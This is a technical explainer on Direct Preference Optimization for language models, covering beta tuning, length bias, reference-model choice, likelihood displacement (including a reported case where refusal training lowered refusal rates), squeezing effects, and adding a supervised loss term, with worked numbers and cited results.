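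The default beta may be too high for some models. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 prompts with responses scored by GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 of the model based on Mistral 7B rose from 7.6% before training to 14.0% with beta at 0.1 and 16.3% at 0.01, but only to 12.4% at 0.005. Tulu 2, built on Llama 2, started at 8.5% and peaked at 10.5% with beta at 0.02. At 0.01 it scored 7.9%, worse than before training, and at 0.005 its output degenerated. The scores do not change smoothly with beta, so the exact optimum is uncertain, but the drop just below it is large enough to make a low beta risky.

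They traced part of the problem to a small set of tokens whose probabilities changed far more than the rest as beta fell. A log-ratio of −10, for example, makes a token about 22,000 times less probable. The KL penalty in DPO's derivation applies to whole responses, so it does little to prevent such extreme changes in individual tokens. Among frequent tokens, the end-of-sequence token lost the most probability, which made the models write longer answers. With beta at 0.01, the Mistral model's average answer was 75% longer than before training.

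### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

The standard loss adds up log-ratios over all the tokens in a response, so length affects the margin. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.02, a response of 300 tokens gains 6 and one of 100 tokens gains 2. The same change per token therefore widens the margin more when the chosen response is long. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, removes this effect by averaging:

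implicit reward = (beta / number of response tokens) × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

If the rejected response in the worked pair has 40 tokens, the average log-ratios are 0.1 and −0.05, a difference of only 0.15. With a beta of 0.1, the margin would be 0.015, which is too small to change the loss much, so averaging requires a larger beta. *Limite 1B* uses a beta of 5, which would give a margin of 0.75.

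*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) claims that summing can instead favour short responses, because longer texts have lower log-probabilities. That argument applies to a loss that uses only the policy's log-probabilities, but DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability for the same text, which is also lower for longer texts.

The arithmetic of the loss is not the only source of length bias in trained models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites experiments in which the implicit reward correlated only weakly with length on preference data like that used in training, but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. Adding an explicit length penalty shortened the outputs, but length still explained 19% to 37% of the variation in implicit reward on the policy's own responses in 11 of 12 settings with the penalty. A developer who checks for length bias only on the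 training pairs could miss it.

The evidence on whether averaging improves answers is mixed. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, used it throughout because an earlier study had found it superior. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) found that it significantly lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which test open-ended answers. The paper's explanation is that averaging maximises reward per token at the expense of total reward. However, the experiment used a variant of DPO that weights tokens unequally, so the result may not hold for the ordinary loss.

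The Hugging Face trainer sums by default and offers averaging as an option. It also has a setting between the two that gives less weight to tokens beyond the length both responses share. Developers who average have to decide which tokens count towards the length. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts the end-of-turn token whenever the loss includes it.

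### Memory and compute

The reference model and the pairs don't change during training, so the reference model's two log-probabilities for each pair are constants. A developer can compute them once, store them, and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. According to Lambert, this reduces peak memory use by 50%.

That figure applies when the model weights take up most of the memory. In full fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser, the policy commonly needs about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen reference model needs only 2. Removing the reference model then saves closer to a tenth of this memory. If a developer trains only an adapter (a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen network), switching the adapter off recovers the reference model without a second copy.

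DPO needs less compute than PPO mainly because scoring a response takes less compute than writing one. A model can score all 300 tokens of an existing response in one parallel pass, but it has to run 300 times in sequence to write a response of that length. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out that DPO also needs no importance sampling. PPO uses importance sampling to correct for learning from responses written by a slightly older version of the policy.

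In experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan, three passes through UltraFeedback took about nine hours on eight graphics cards. This figure excludes the work of generating and labelling the pairs, which a developer can avoid only by reusing an existing dataset.

### Choosing the reference model

Ideally, the reference model is the supervised fine-tuned model that wrote the responses in the preference data. Public datasets often contain responses from other models, and the developer may not have access to those models.

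Rafailov and colleagues used a set of 170,000 dialogues from the AI company Anthropic, whose responses came from an unknown model. They therefore first fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a general pretrained model, on the chosen responses alone and used the result as the reference model for DPO. This reduces the mismatch between the reference model and the model that generated the responses. The fine-tuning finishes before preference training starts, unlike the supervised term that some recipes add to the DPO loss.

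A developer can also pick a reference model that is stronger than the policy. Liu, Liu and Cohan tried two, and the best length-controlled win rates across the values of beta they tested were:

| Policy | Before DPO | Own copy as reference | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 as reference | Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 7.57% | 16.25% | 20.25% | 15.37% |
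| Tulu 2 7B | 8.50% | 10.46% | 7.85% | 11.17% |

Each policy did best with a reference model from its own family, and the researchers suggest that the two models need to be similar. This is plausible, but it rests on four results, and they had no way of measuring similarity. The models evidently don't need a shared tokeniser, since Tulu 2 and Llama 3 split text differently and the loss needs only one total per response from the reference model. The best beta in both successful combinations was 1.0, far above the 0.01 and 0.02 that worked best when each policy's own copy was the reference. Even with this gain, the Mistral policy's 20.25% was just below the 20.55% that its reference model scored by itself.

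Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, explain the effect of a different reference model through the gradient weight. The factor σ(−margin) can also be written as

σ( beta × reference log-odds − beta × policy log-odds )

where the log-odds are the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. Suppose the policy gives both responses the same probability and beta is 0.1. If the reference model's log-odds are 20, the pair starts with a factor of 0.88, and if they are −20, it starts with 0.12. The reference model thus directs training towards pairs whose labels it agrees with. (The loss no longer starts at 0.693 in this case.)

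Their method uses this by training twice. They first train a policy with DPO or a related method, then retrain the original model on the same pairs, with the trained policy as the reference model. Across models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by an average of 2.5 points and the win rate on Arena-Hard by 2.6. Liu, Liu and Cohan had tried much the same thing with their Mistral model, but the best of five values of beta raised its score only from 16.24% to 16.75%. The other four gave lower scores than the first round of training. The second run may therefore help, but it takes more compute and needs its own tuning.

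Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the choice of reference model hardly matters. They trained a half-billion-parameter model against seven reference models, ranging from a copy of itself to a 14-billion-parameter model. Six of the seven, each used alone, generally beat mixtures of all seven. They liken the reference model to the penalty in ridge regression, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme while the data determine the answer. But they measured how often the trained model gave the chosen response in a test pair a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. Liu, Liu and Cohan judged newly written answers, which is closer to what a developer cares about, and found that a poor choice of reference model did visible harm.

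The loss can also be computed without a reference model. When Liu, Liu and Cohan removed the reference model and changed nothing else except beta, the Mistral model's best score was 12.84%, and its answers were about twice as long as with DPO. SimPO, which is designed to work without one, averages log-probabilities over length and requires the chosen response to score higher than the rejected one by a set amount. Pan and colleagues note that SimPO can outperform DPO but is less robust and carries a greater risk of the model losing earlier abilities.

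Another option is to update the reference model during training. The Hugging Face trainer can replace it every 512 steps with a blend of 60% current policy and 40% old reference model. This lets the policy move further from its starting point, and it means the trainer can't store the reference log-probabilities in advance.

### Reading the training logs

The Hugging Face trainer logs the average implicit reward of chosen and of rejected responses, the average margin, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. For the worked pair, it would record rewards of 0.3 and −0.2 and a margin of 0.5, and count the pair as correct. A negative reward for chosen responses means that they have become less probable than under the reference model, which does not by itself mean that training has failed.

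The values can look strange to newcomers. In *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a user asks about chosen rewards of 15 and rejected rewards of −35. If beta was 0.1, these correspond to log-ratios of 150 and −350. The average margin is 50, where a pair's gradient weight is practically zero. The weight is already below 1% of beta at a margin of 5, so most of the useful training had probably happened long before.

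A pair can also count as correct when the policy gives the rejected response the higher probability, because accuracy measures change from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −45, and training moves these to −57 and −47. The margin is again 0.5 and the pair counts as correct, but the rejected response is still about 22,000 times more probable under the policy. With beta at 0.1, Liu, Liu and Cohan's Mistral model had an accuracy of 72% on validation pairs but gave the chosen response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them. Part of that gap may be due to length, since a long response has a low probability even when it is good.

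Both numbers are unreliable guides to the quality of new answers. They were highest at the smallest beta tested, 0.005, where accuracy reached 77% and the policy gave the chosen response the higher probability in 70% of pairs. But the win rate at that beta was four points below its peak, and a developer would find this decline only by sampling answers from the policy and having them judged.

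## Why the preferred answer can become less probable

The margin of a preference pair can grow while its chosen response becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as training that reduces the loss but leaves the average log-probability of the chosen responses in the dataset below its starting value. They apply the same test to single pairs.

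When the preferred answer loses probability, other responses must gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

### How the loss allows the fall

In the worked pair from the previous section, the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −45 and the rejected one −48. Suppose training changes the policy's log-probabilities to −60 and −90. The log-ratios are then −15 and −42, the margin is 0.1 × 27 = 2.7, and the loss has dropped from 0.474 to 0.065. But the chosen response is now about 3.3 million times less probable than under the reference model.

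Adding the same amount to both log-ratios leaves the loss unchanged, so very different policies can have the same loss on this pair:

| Chosen, log-probability | Rejected, log-probability | Log-ratios | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −18 | −48 | 27 and 0 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| −45 | −75 | 0 and −27 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| −60 | −90 | −15 and −42 | 2.7 | 0.065 |

Which of these outcomes training approaches depends on the gradients. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_r for that of the rejected response. A small step of gradient descent on the pair moves the parameters in the direction g_c − g_r, and the two log-probabilities change in proportion to

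chosen: ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r

rejected: g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖²

The first quantity minus the second is ‖g_c − g_r‖², which is never negative, so a small enough step never narrows the margin. The chosen response still loses probability whenever g_c · g_r is larger than ‖g_c‖². For example, if g_c has length 1, g_r has length 3 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5, the changes are −0.5 for the chosen response and −7.5 for the rejected one.

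The preferred response therefore becomes less probable only if the two responses' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response has the longer one. Improbable responses tend to have long gradients. A model computes token probabilities from raw scores called logits, and the derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This derivative grows as training makes the rejected response less probable, but the factor σ(−margin) shrinks and eventually stops the process. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports a toy problem in which DPO drove the probabilities of both responses to zero.

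### Pairs that differ in a few tokens

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) gave an early explanation. They traced the fall in probability to pairs with a small edit distance, which is the number of tokens that must change to turn one response into the other.

Suppose two solutions to a maths problem differ only in one digit in the middle. The tokens before the digit have the same context in both solutions, so their terms cancel. At the digit, training favours the right one over the wrong one. After it, the words are the same but their contexts differ slightly. If the policy gives the next word a probability of 0.9 after the right digit and 0.6 after the wrong one, the chosen solution pushes that word's logit up by 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the rejected solution pushes it down by 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

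If the model represents the two contexts almost identically, the two pushes act on the same logit and the net effect is −0.3, so the word becomes less likely even after the right digit. This can happen at every remaining position, while the gain occurs at only one, so the chosen solution as a whole can lose probability. The argument is weaker for a model that clearly separates the two contexts, because the downward push then mostly affects the text after the wrong digit.

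Pal and colleagues responded with DPOP, which adds a penalty to the DPO loss when the model gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does.

### Similar hidden representations

Razin and colleagues showed that displacement can occur even with one-token responses and a single training example. Their prompts contain a statement and ask the model to agree or disagree. They gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, then trained it with DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

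| Model | Preferred over | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", "yes", and "No" after a space |
| Gemma 2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", "no" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", "sure" |
| Llama 3 8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes", and "Yes" after a space |

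The results were similar with IPO in place of DPO, and with base models that had not gone through supervised fine-tuning. Earlier papers attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interactions between training examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning stage. These experiments show that displacement can occur without multiple training examples, multiple tokens or prior fine-tuning, though any of these may still make it worse.

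Their explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding, and stores another vector for each token, the unembedding. A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of the two vectors. Training on a pair of single-token answers moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points in that direction, regardless of the token's meaning.

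A toy case with two-dimensional unembeddings shows how a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" can start answering "Yes". Let "No" be (2, 0), "Never" (3, 1) and "Yes" (−2, 0). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, −1), and its dot products with the three tokens are −2, −4 and 2. Moving the hidden embedding in this direction therefore makes "No" more probable relative to "Never", but makes "Yes" more probable relative to both. If the starting probabilities are 0.85 for "No", 0.05 for "Never" and 0.10 for "Yes", a small move changes their log-probabilities in the proportions −0.3, −2.3 and +3.7. This happens because "No" and "Never" share a large component that means refusal or denial, and training the model away from "Never" reduces that component. In real training the unembeddings move too, which partly limits the fall in the preferred token's probability.

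For longer responses, the hidden embeddings at all positions matter as well. Razin and colleagues summarise their effect in the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If H_c is the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response and H_r the sum over the rejected response, then

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

The score has the same form as the condition on the gradients, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the probability of the chosen response. If H_c has length 10, H_r has length 15 and the cosine between them is 0.9, the score is 135 − 100 = 35. With the same cosine and an H_r of length 8, it is 72 − 100 = −28. Longer responses usually have longer summed embeddings, because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive dot products with one another. Pairs with a high score therefore often have a rejected response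 longer than the chosen one.

The score comes from a simplified theory. Razin and colleagues treat each hidden embedding as a parameter that training can adjust freely, whereas in a real network all the embeddings depend on shared weights. They also assume very small training steps and set to 1 each of a group of coefficients that they found to be mostly positive.

To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES, took a group of 512 at each of five points from lowest to highest, and trained models with DPO on each group separately. The order of the groups by CHES exactly matched their order by change in chosen log-probability. Groups with high scores had severe displacement, while in groups with low scores the chosen responses became more probable. The results were similar on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm.

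In the same test, edit distance did not predict the fall in probability. When pairs were ranked and grouped by edit distance, the chosen responses became more probable in almost every group, and the few falls were minor. This is good evidence against edit distance as a general warning sign. But UltraFeedback consists of free-form answers, so the test is weaker evidence about datasets built from near-identical pairs, such as corrected solutions to one maths problem.

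### Refusal training that produced compliance

Razin and colleagues also found a case in which displacement made models less safe. They took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained them to refuse more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one response was a refusal, they marked it as preferred. If both or neither were refusals, a separate reward model chose the preferred response.

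For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so most of the data taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. After DPO, Gemma refused 54.8% of the training prompts, down from 80.5%, and Llama refused 33.4%, down from 74.4%. Refusal rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. These drops are hard to explain as the trade-off between refusals and helpfulness that is common in safety training, because nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness.

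To stop the refusal rate from falling, Razin and colleagues trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after dividing the scores by length so as not to favour pairs with short rejected responses. The refusal rate rose instead. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. Adding a supervised loss on the chosen response also prevented the fall, though the refusal rate rose less than with filtering. DPO on human-labelled responses from a varied set of other models did not cause displacement.

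Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained separately on the two-refusal pairs and the two-non-refusal pairs, refusal rates fell both times. In this dataset, a developer could target much the same pairs by checking whether the two responses differ in the behaviour training is meant to change. CHES is more useful where no simple label exists for that behaviour, and computing it takes one forward pass over the data.

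The experiment used small models and a narrow set of prompts, but the setting is realistic. Developers often take a model that already behaves fairly well and train it further on its own responses, and such a model will often produce two responses of the same kind.

### A reference model trained on the chosen answers

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that under a common recipe the chosen responses should be expected to lose probability. Their argument uses an identity that holds for any policy π. Draw responses from the reference model and average their implicit rewards:

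average of beta × log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) = −beta × KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The identity follows from the definition of the divergence, which is the average of log(π_ref / π) over responses from the reference model. Inverting the fraction changes the sign of the logarithm. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model and both sides are zero. Once the policy differs from the reference model, the right side is negative, so the average implicit reward is too. The RLHF objective uses the divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the policy's responses.

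This does not yet apply to the chosen responses. In the example of responses A, B and C from the derivation of DPO, the reference probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the implicit rewards at the optimum are −0.33, 0.67 and −1.33. These rewards average −0.23 under the reference model, but the best response, B, becomes more probable. If annotators usually pick B, the chosen responses become more probable on average.

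The original DPO paper recommends making the reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the model that wrote the data is unavailable. If that fine-tuning works perfectly, the reference model's responses have the same distribution as the chosen responses, so averaging over either gives the same result. The identity then implies that the chosen responses lose probability on average. Supervised fine-tuning has already made them as probable as possible, so any further change can only lower their probability.

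Rafailov and colleagues tested this by training Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses both fell while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward had no clear trend, and the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero.

*MaPPO* (2025), which proposes a variant of DPO, overstates the argument by summarising it as a proof that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response. The conclusion depends on fine-tuning having matched the distribution of chosen responses, which a short run on a limited dataset does only roughly. In the groups with low CHES scores, chosen responses became more probable. The identity also doesn't show which responses become more probable, or whether they are any good.

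The argument is not specific to DPO. Any policy that differs from such a reference model, including one trained with PPO, has a negative average log-ratio on responses drawn from the reference model. A modest fall in the probability of the chosen responses after supervised fine-tuning on them is therefore weak evidence of a fault in DPO. However, Rafailov and colleagues do see a risk of overfitting, because under this recipe DPO lowers the probability of all the responses in the data in favour of ones it has extrapolated.

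### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, study how training on one example changes a model's predictions on others. In their account, when an update pushes down a response that was already improbable, most of the lost probability moves to whatever was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect.

It follows from the softmax function, which converts logits into probabilities. Lowering the log-probability of a token reduces that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to the other token's current probability. Take four possible next tokens, and push down only the last one with a step size of 1:

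| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| D (rejected) | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token lost less than one percentage point of probability, but A gained ten. Nearly all of that gain came from B and C, which the update was not meant to affect. If B belonged to a good answer, that answer became less likely.

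DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can cancel the effect. At the first token where the two responses differ, they share a context, so the two pushes change all the other logits by equal and opposite amounts. The chosen token's logit rises, the rejected token's falls, and the rest stay the same. At later tokens the contexts differ, so the push on the rejected response is not exactly cancelled. The effect should be strongest when the rejected responses come from a different model, because the policy then assigns low probability to many of their tokens.

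*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports the predicted pattern for pairs of correct and incorrect code. During DPO, the model's confidence fell for the chosen responses, the rejected responses and similar versions of both, with the largest falls for the rejected responses and their variants. The probability moved to the model's most likely output. Under supervised fine-tuning, confidence in the chosen responses stayed stable. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, links the effect to easy negatives, meaning rejected responses that already have low probability under the model. The factor σ(−margin) is small for such pairs, but the paper argues that it is often not small enough to offset their large gradients. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise attributes squeezing to pushing probabilities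 down in the wrong way, which implies that better control of the negative updates could prevent it.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, doubt that an analysis of a single update can explain a whole training run. At each earlier checkpoint of a fully trained DPO model, they measured whether the upward push on chosen responses and the downward push on rejected ones moved the model towards the answers it gave to new prompts once training was complete.

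For Pythia 2.8B trained on UltraFeedback, the push on chosen responses did the most to move the model towards its final answers on prompts like those in the training data, and the push on rejected responses had no clear effect of this kind. On prompts from a different dataset, the push on rejected responses moved the model away from its final answers at first and towards them later. A smaller Qwen model changed in a similar way. These results don't contradict the arithmetic of a single step, but they make it unlikely that squeezing alone determines what a DPO model ends up generating. The method only measures whether updates move the model towards or away from one final answer per prompt, so it cannot show where all the probability goes.

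### Harmless and harmful falls

The chosen response in the worked pair started with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, so a model that never produced it would behave the same in practice. The fall in its probability matters because of what happens to other responses that share its tokens and meaning.

In the worked pair, the same drop of 15 in total log-probability could reflect very different changes, depending on how it is distributed over the response's 30 tokens. If it is spread evenly, each token becomes about 61% as likely as before, which might be only a change in wording. If it all falls on the first token of a refusal, the model has practically stopped opening its refusals that way, and it might now refuse differently or answer the request.

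When a task has many acceptable answers, the probability lost by the preferred answer can shift to other good answers. A request for a summary or advice has thousands of good replies, so a model can become less likely to give the one in the dataset without getting worse. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved general instruction following in many published models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. When few answers are acceptable, more of the alternatives are wrong. This applies to refusals and to mathematics, where some experiments have found losses in accuracy. But a maths problem with a single correct result usually has many valid solutions, so one written solution can become less probable without making the correct result less probable.

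The size of the fall in the preferred answer's probability is a poor guide to the harm. In the single-token experiments, Llama's probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of "yes". Gemma's probability of "No" dropped only from 0.65 to 0.44, but some of the lost probability went to "yes". Razin and colleagues say it is generally difficult to characterise which long responses will gain probability.

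### Changing the divergence

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, look for a cause in the KL penalty itself. KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, each defined by a function f of the probability ratio t = π / π_ref:

sum over responses of π_ref(y | x) × f( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

For the KL divergence, f(t) = t log t. With another f, the derivation of DPO can still work, and the implicit reward becomes beta × f′(t), where f′ is the derivative of f. For KL this is beta × (log t + 1), and the constant cancels in the margin.

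Pipano and colleagues prove that the same loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. The penalty depends on t log t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. This function is smallest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, not at t = 1. When the penalty covers every response, lowering one ratio below 1 means raising another, and the total cannot fall below zero. But under the weaker objective, the policy can reduce the penalty by making all the responses in the data less probable and moving the probability elsewhere.

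They prove that if some response outside the data has a reward at least as high as that of every response in it, the optimum of the weaker objective gives each response in the data at most 37% of its reference probability. The condition is mild, since a prompt usually has only two responses in the data. The result does not show that training with DPO will reach this optimum, because other policies minimise the same loss.

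To resist displacement, f must have its minimum at 1 or above. Their method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)² / 2, which has its minimum at exactly 1. The implicit reward is then

(beta / t) × log t

In SquaredPO, the coefficient in front of the logarithm grows as a response becomes less probable. With beta at 0.1, a response that falls to a tenth of its reference probability has an implicit reward of −2.3. In DPO, the probability must fall by a factor of about ten billion to give the same reward. Small falls in probability therefore have a large effect on the SquaredPO margin, widening it when the rejected response becomes less probable and narrowing it when the chosen response does.

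Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs (passes through the data), and had GPT-4 compare the results with the original model:

| Epochs | SquaredPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less probable in the first epoch kept losing probability in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, only 4.21% did. Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but less, and the most extreme drops disappeared.

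In this comparison, SquaredPO damaged the model much less than DPO did over a long run, but it hardly improved on the original model at any point. After one epoch, DPO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval 2 as well, with a length-controlled win rate of 29.6% against 29.2%. The comparison used standard DPO settings, and SquaredPO might do better with settings chosen for it. The win rates come from one model and one dataset, with training limited to a small set of added weights. Pipano and colleagues prove that their condition on f is necessary for avoiding displacement, but they leave open whether any condition is sufficient.

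### Keeping the similar pairs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, review the explanations for displacement and, following Razin and colleagues, emphasise the role of the data. They argue that DPO works when the better response in a pair is clearly distinct from the worse one, but that a margin-based loss can do harm when the two are similar. They object to filtering out such pairs because these may still contain useful information.

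Their method, ComPO, first sets aside the pairs whose two responses have nearly the same log-probability under the reference model (within 3 of each other) and trains with DPO on the rest. For the pairs set aside, it makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one makes the chosen responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable. It then combines the results into a single update. A change that lowers both probabilities counts as a failure, even if it widens the margin between them.

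Removing the similar pairs made little difference on its own. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 went from 24.1% to 23.9% for Mistral 7B Instruct and from 32.6% to 32.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gap in log-probability is an imperfect proxy for ambiguity, and that CHES may separate pairs better. This is plausible, since two responses with entirely different content can have the same probability.

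Adding the ComPO stage raised the win rates to 26.2% and 35.8%, using only 100 of the similar pairs. There is little evidence that it did so by preventing displacement. Chen and colleagues report the log-probabilities of one pair for each of two models. In one run with Llama, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −46.761 to −46.728, and that of the rejected response fell from −47.410 to −47.520. These are the intended changes, but the method selects for them, and the researchers themselves describe the measurement as a sanity check. On Arena-Hard, Mistral's win rate was lower with ComPO (10.5%) than with ordinary DPO (14.4%), possibly because the ComPO model's answers were shorter and that benchmark does not correct for length.

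## The supervised term, its form and its effect on the gradient

A simple way to stop the chosen response from losing probability is to keep training on it directly. The combined loss, also written DPO+NLL, does this by adding a supervised term to the DPO loss:

combined loss = DPO loss + alpha × NLL of the chosen response

The developer sets the coefficient alpha. Neither the rejected response nor the reference model appears in the new term. The term adds almost no computation, because DPO already needs the chosen response's log-probability. In *Rethinking DPO*, training a half-billion-parameter model took 6 hours 12 minutes with the term and 6 hours 10 minutes without it.

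### Summed and per-token forms

The NLL of a response can be the sum over its tokens or the average per token. The gradient analysis in *Rethinking DPO* uses the sum. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) use the average in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They trained a model on its own correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems, tried values of alpha from 0.25 to 2, and settled on 1, with beta at 0.1.

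The chosen response in the worked pair has 30 tokens and a log-probability of −42, so its NLL is 42 when summed and 1.4 per token. The DPO loss for that pair is 0.474. For either form, the gradient of the combined loss is

−( beta × σ(−margin) + alpha / n ) × ∇ log π(chosen | x) + beta × σ(−margin) × ∇ log π(rejected | x)

where n is the number of tokens in the chosen response for the per-token form and 1 for the summed form. DPO alone gives both responses a weight of 0.038 in the worked pair. With alpha at 1, the per-token term adds 1/30, or 0.033, to the upward pull on the chosen response, for a total of 0.071. The downward push on the rejected response stays at 0.038.

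The DPO weight shrinks as the margin grows, but the supervised weight does not. The table shows the supervised weight divided by the DPO weight, with alpha at 1 and beta at 0.1:

| Margin | DPO weight | Per-token, 30 tokens | Per-token, 300 tokens | Summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 0.038 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 26 |
| 3 | 0.005 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 211 |

The same coefficient can therefore make the supervised term a minor correction or nearly the whole update. If a developer copies an alpha of 1 from a recipe that averages the loss over each response's tokens into code that sums it, the term becomes 30 times stronger for a 30-token response and 300 times stronger for a 300-token one. Software can also average over all the chosen tokens in a batch, which gives a 300-token response ten times the influence of a 30-token one.

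### How strong the pull has to be

The supervised term does not have to outweigh the DPO loss to stop the chosen response from falling. As before, let g_c and g_r be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Write w for the DPO weight and a for the supervised weight, alpha / n. After a small step on one pair, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

chosen: (w + a) × ‖g_c‖² − w × g_c · g_r

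rejected: (w + a) × g_c · g_r − w × ‖g_r‖²

In the earlier example, g_c had length 1, g_r had length 3 and the cosine between them was 0.5, so DPO alone lowered the chosen response's probability. Adding the supervised term raises that probability instead once a exceeds half of w. The per-token term passes that threshold in the worked pair. If the chosen response had 300 tokens and the gradients were the same, it would lose probability even with the per-token term until the margin reached about 2.6.

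Because the gradients overlap, training on the chosen response can also raise the probability of the rejected one. In this example, the rejected response still loses probability at a margin of 0.5. At a margin of 3, the supervised term dominates and both responses gain probability, although the chosen one gains more. When Pang and colleagues trained on the chosen solutions without the DPO loss, the rejected solutions also gained probability and became almost as probable as the chosen ones. With the combined loss, the chosen solutions gained probability and the rejected ones lost it.

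### Answers missing from the pairs

The supervised term also changes which policies minimise the loss. In the three-answer counterexample from the derivation, where the only comparison favoured answer 1 over answer 2, DPO's loss could reach its minimum with a probability of 0.1 for answer 1 and 0.9 for answer 3. If a and b are now the policy's probabilities for answers 1 and 2, the combined loss is

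log( 1 + (b / a)^beta ) − alpha × log a

For any positive alpha, the only minimum is at a = 1 and b = 0. The stray policy has a loss of 2.30 × alpha, so it is no longer a solution. With alpha at 0.01, however, its loss is only 0.023 above the minimum, and the gradient moving it away is small.

Disagreement among annotators shows the cost of a large coefficient. Take the version of the example in which the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 and annotators prefer answer 1 to answer 2 73% of the time. Answer 1 is then the chosen response in 73% of the pairs and answer 2 in the rest. With beta at 0.1, the exact minimum of the combined loss is:

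| Alpha | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.02% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90.6% | 9.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 75.1% | 24.9% | 0 |
| supervised term alone | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 |

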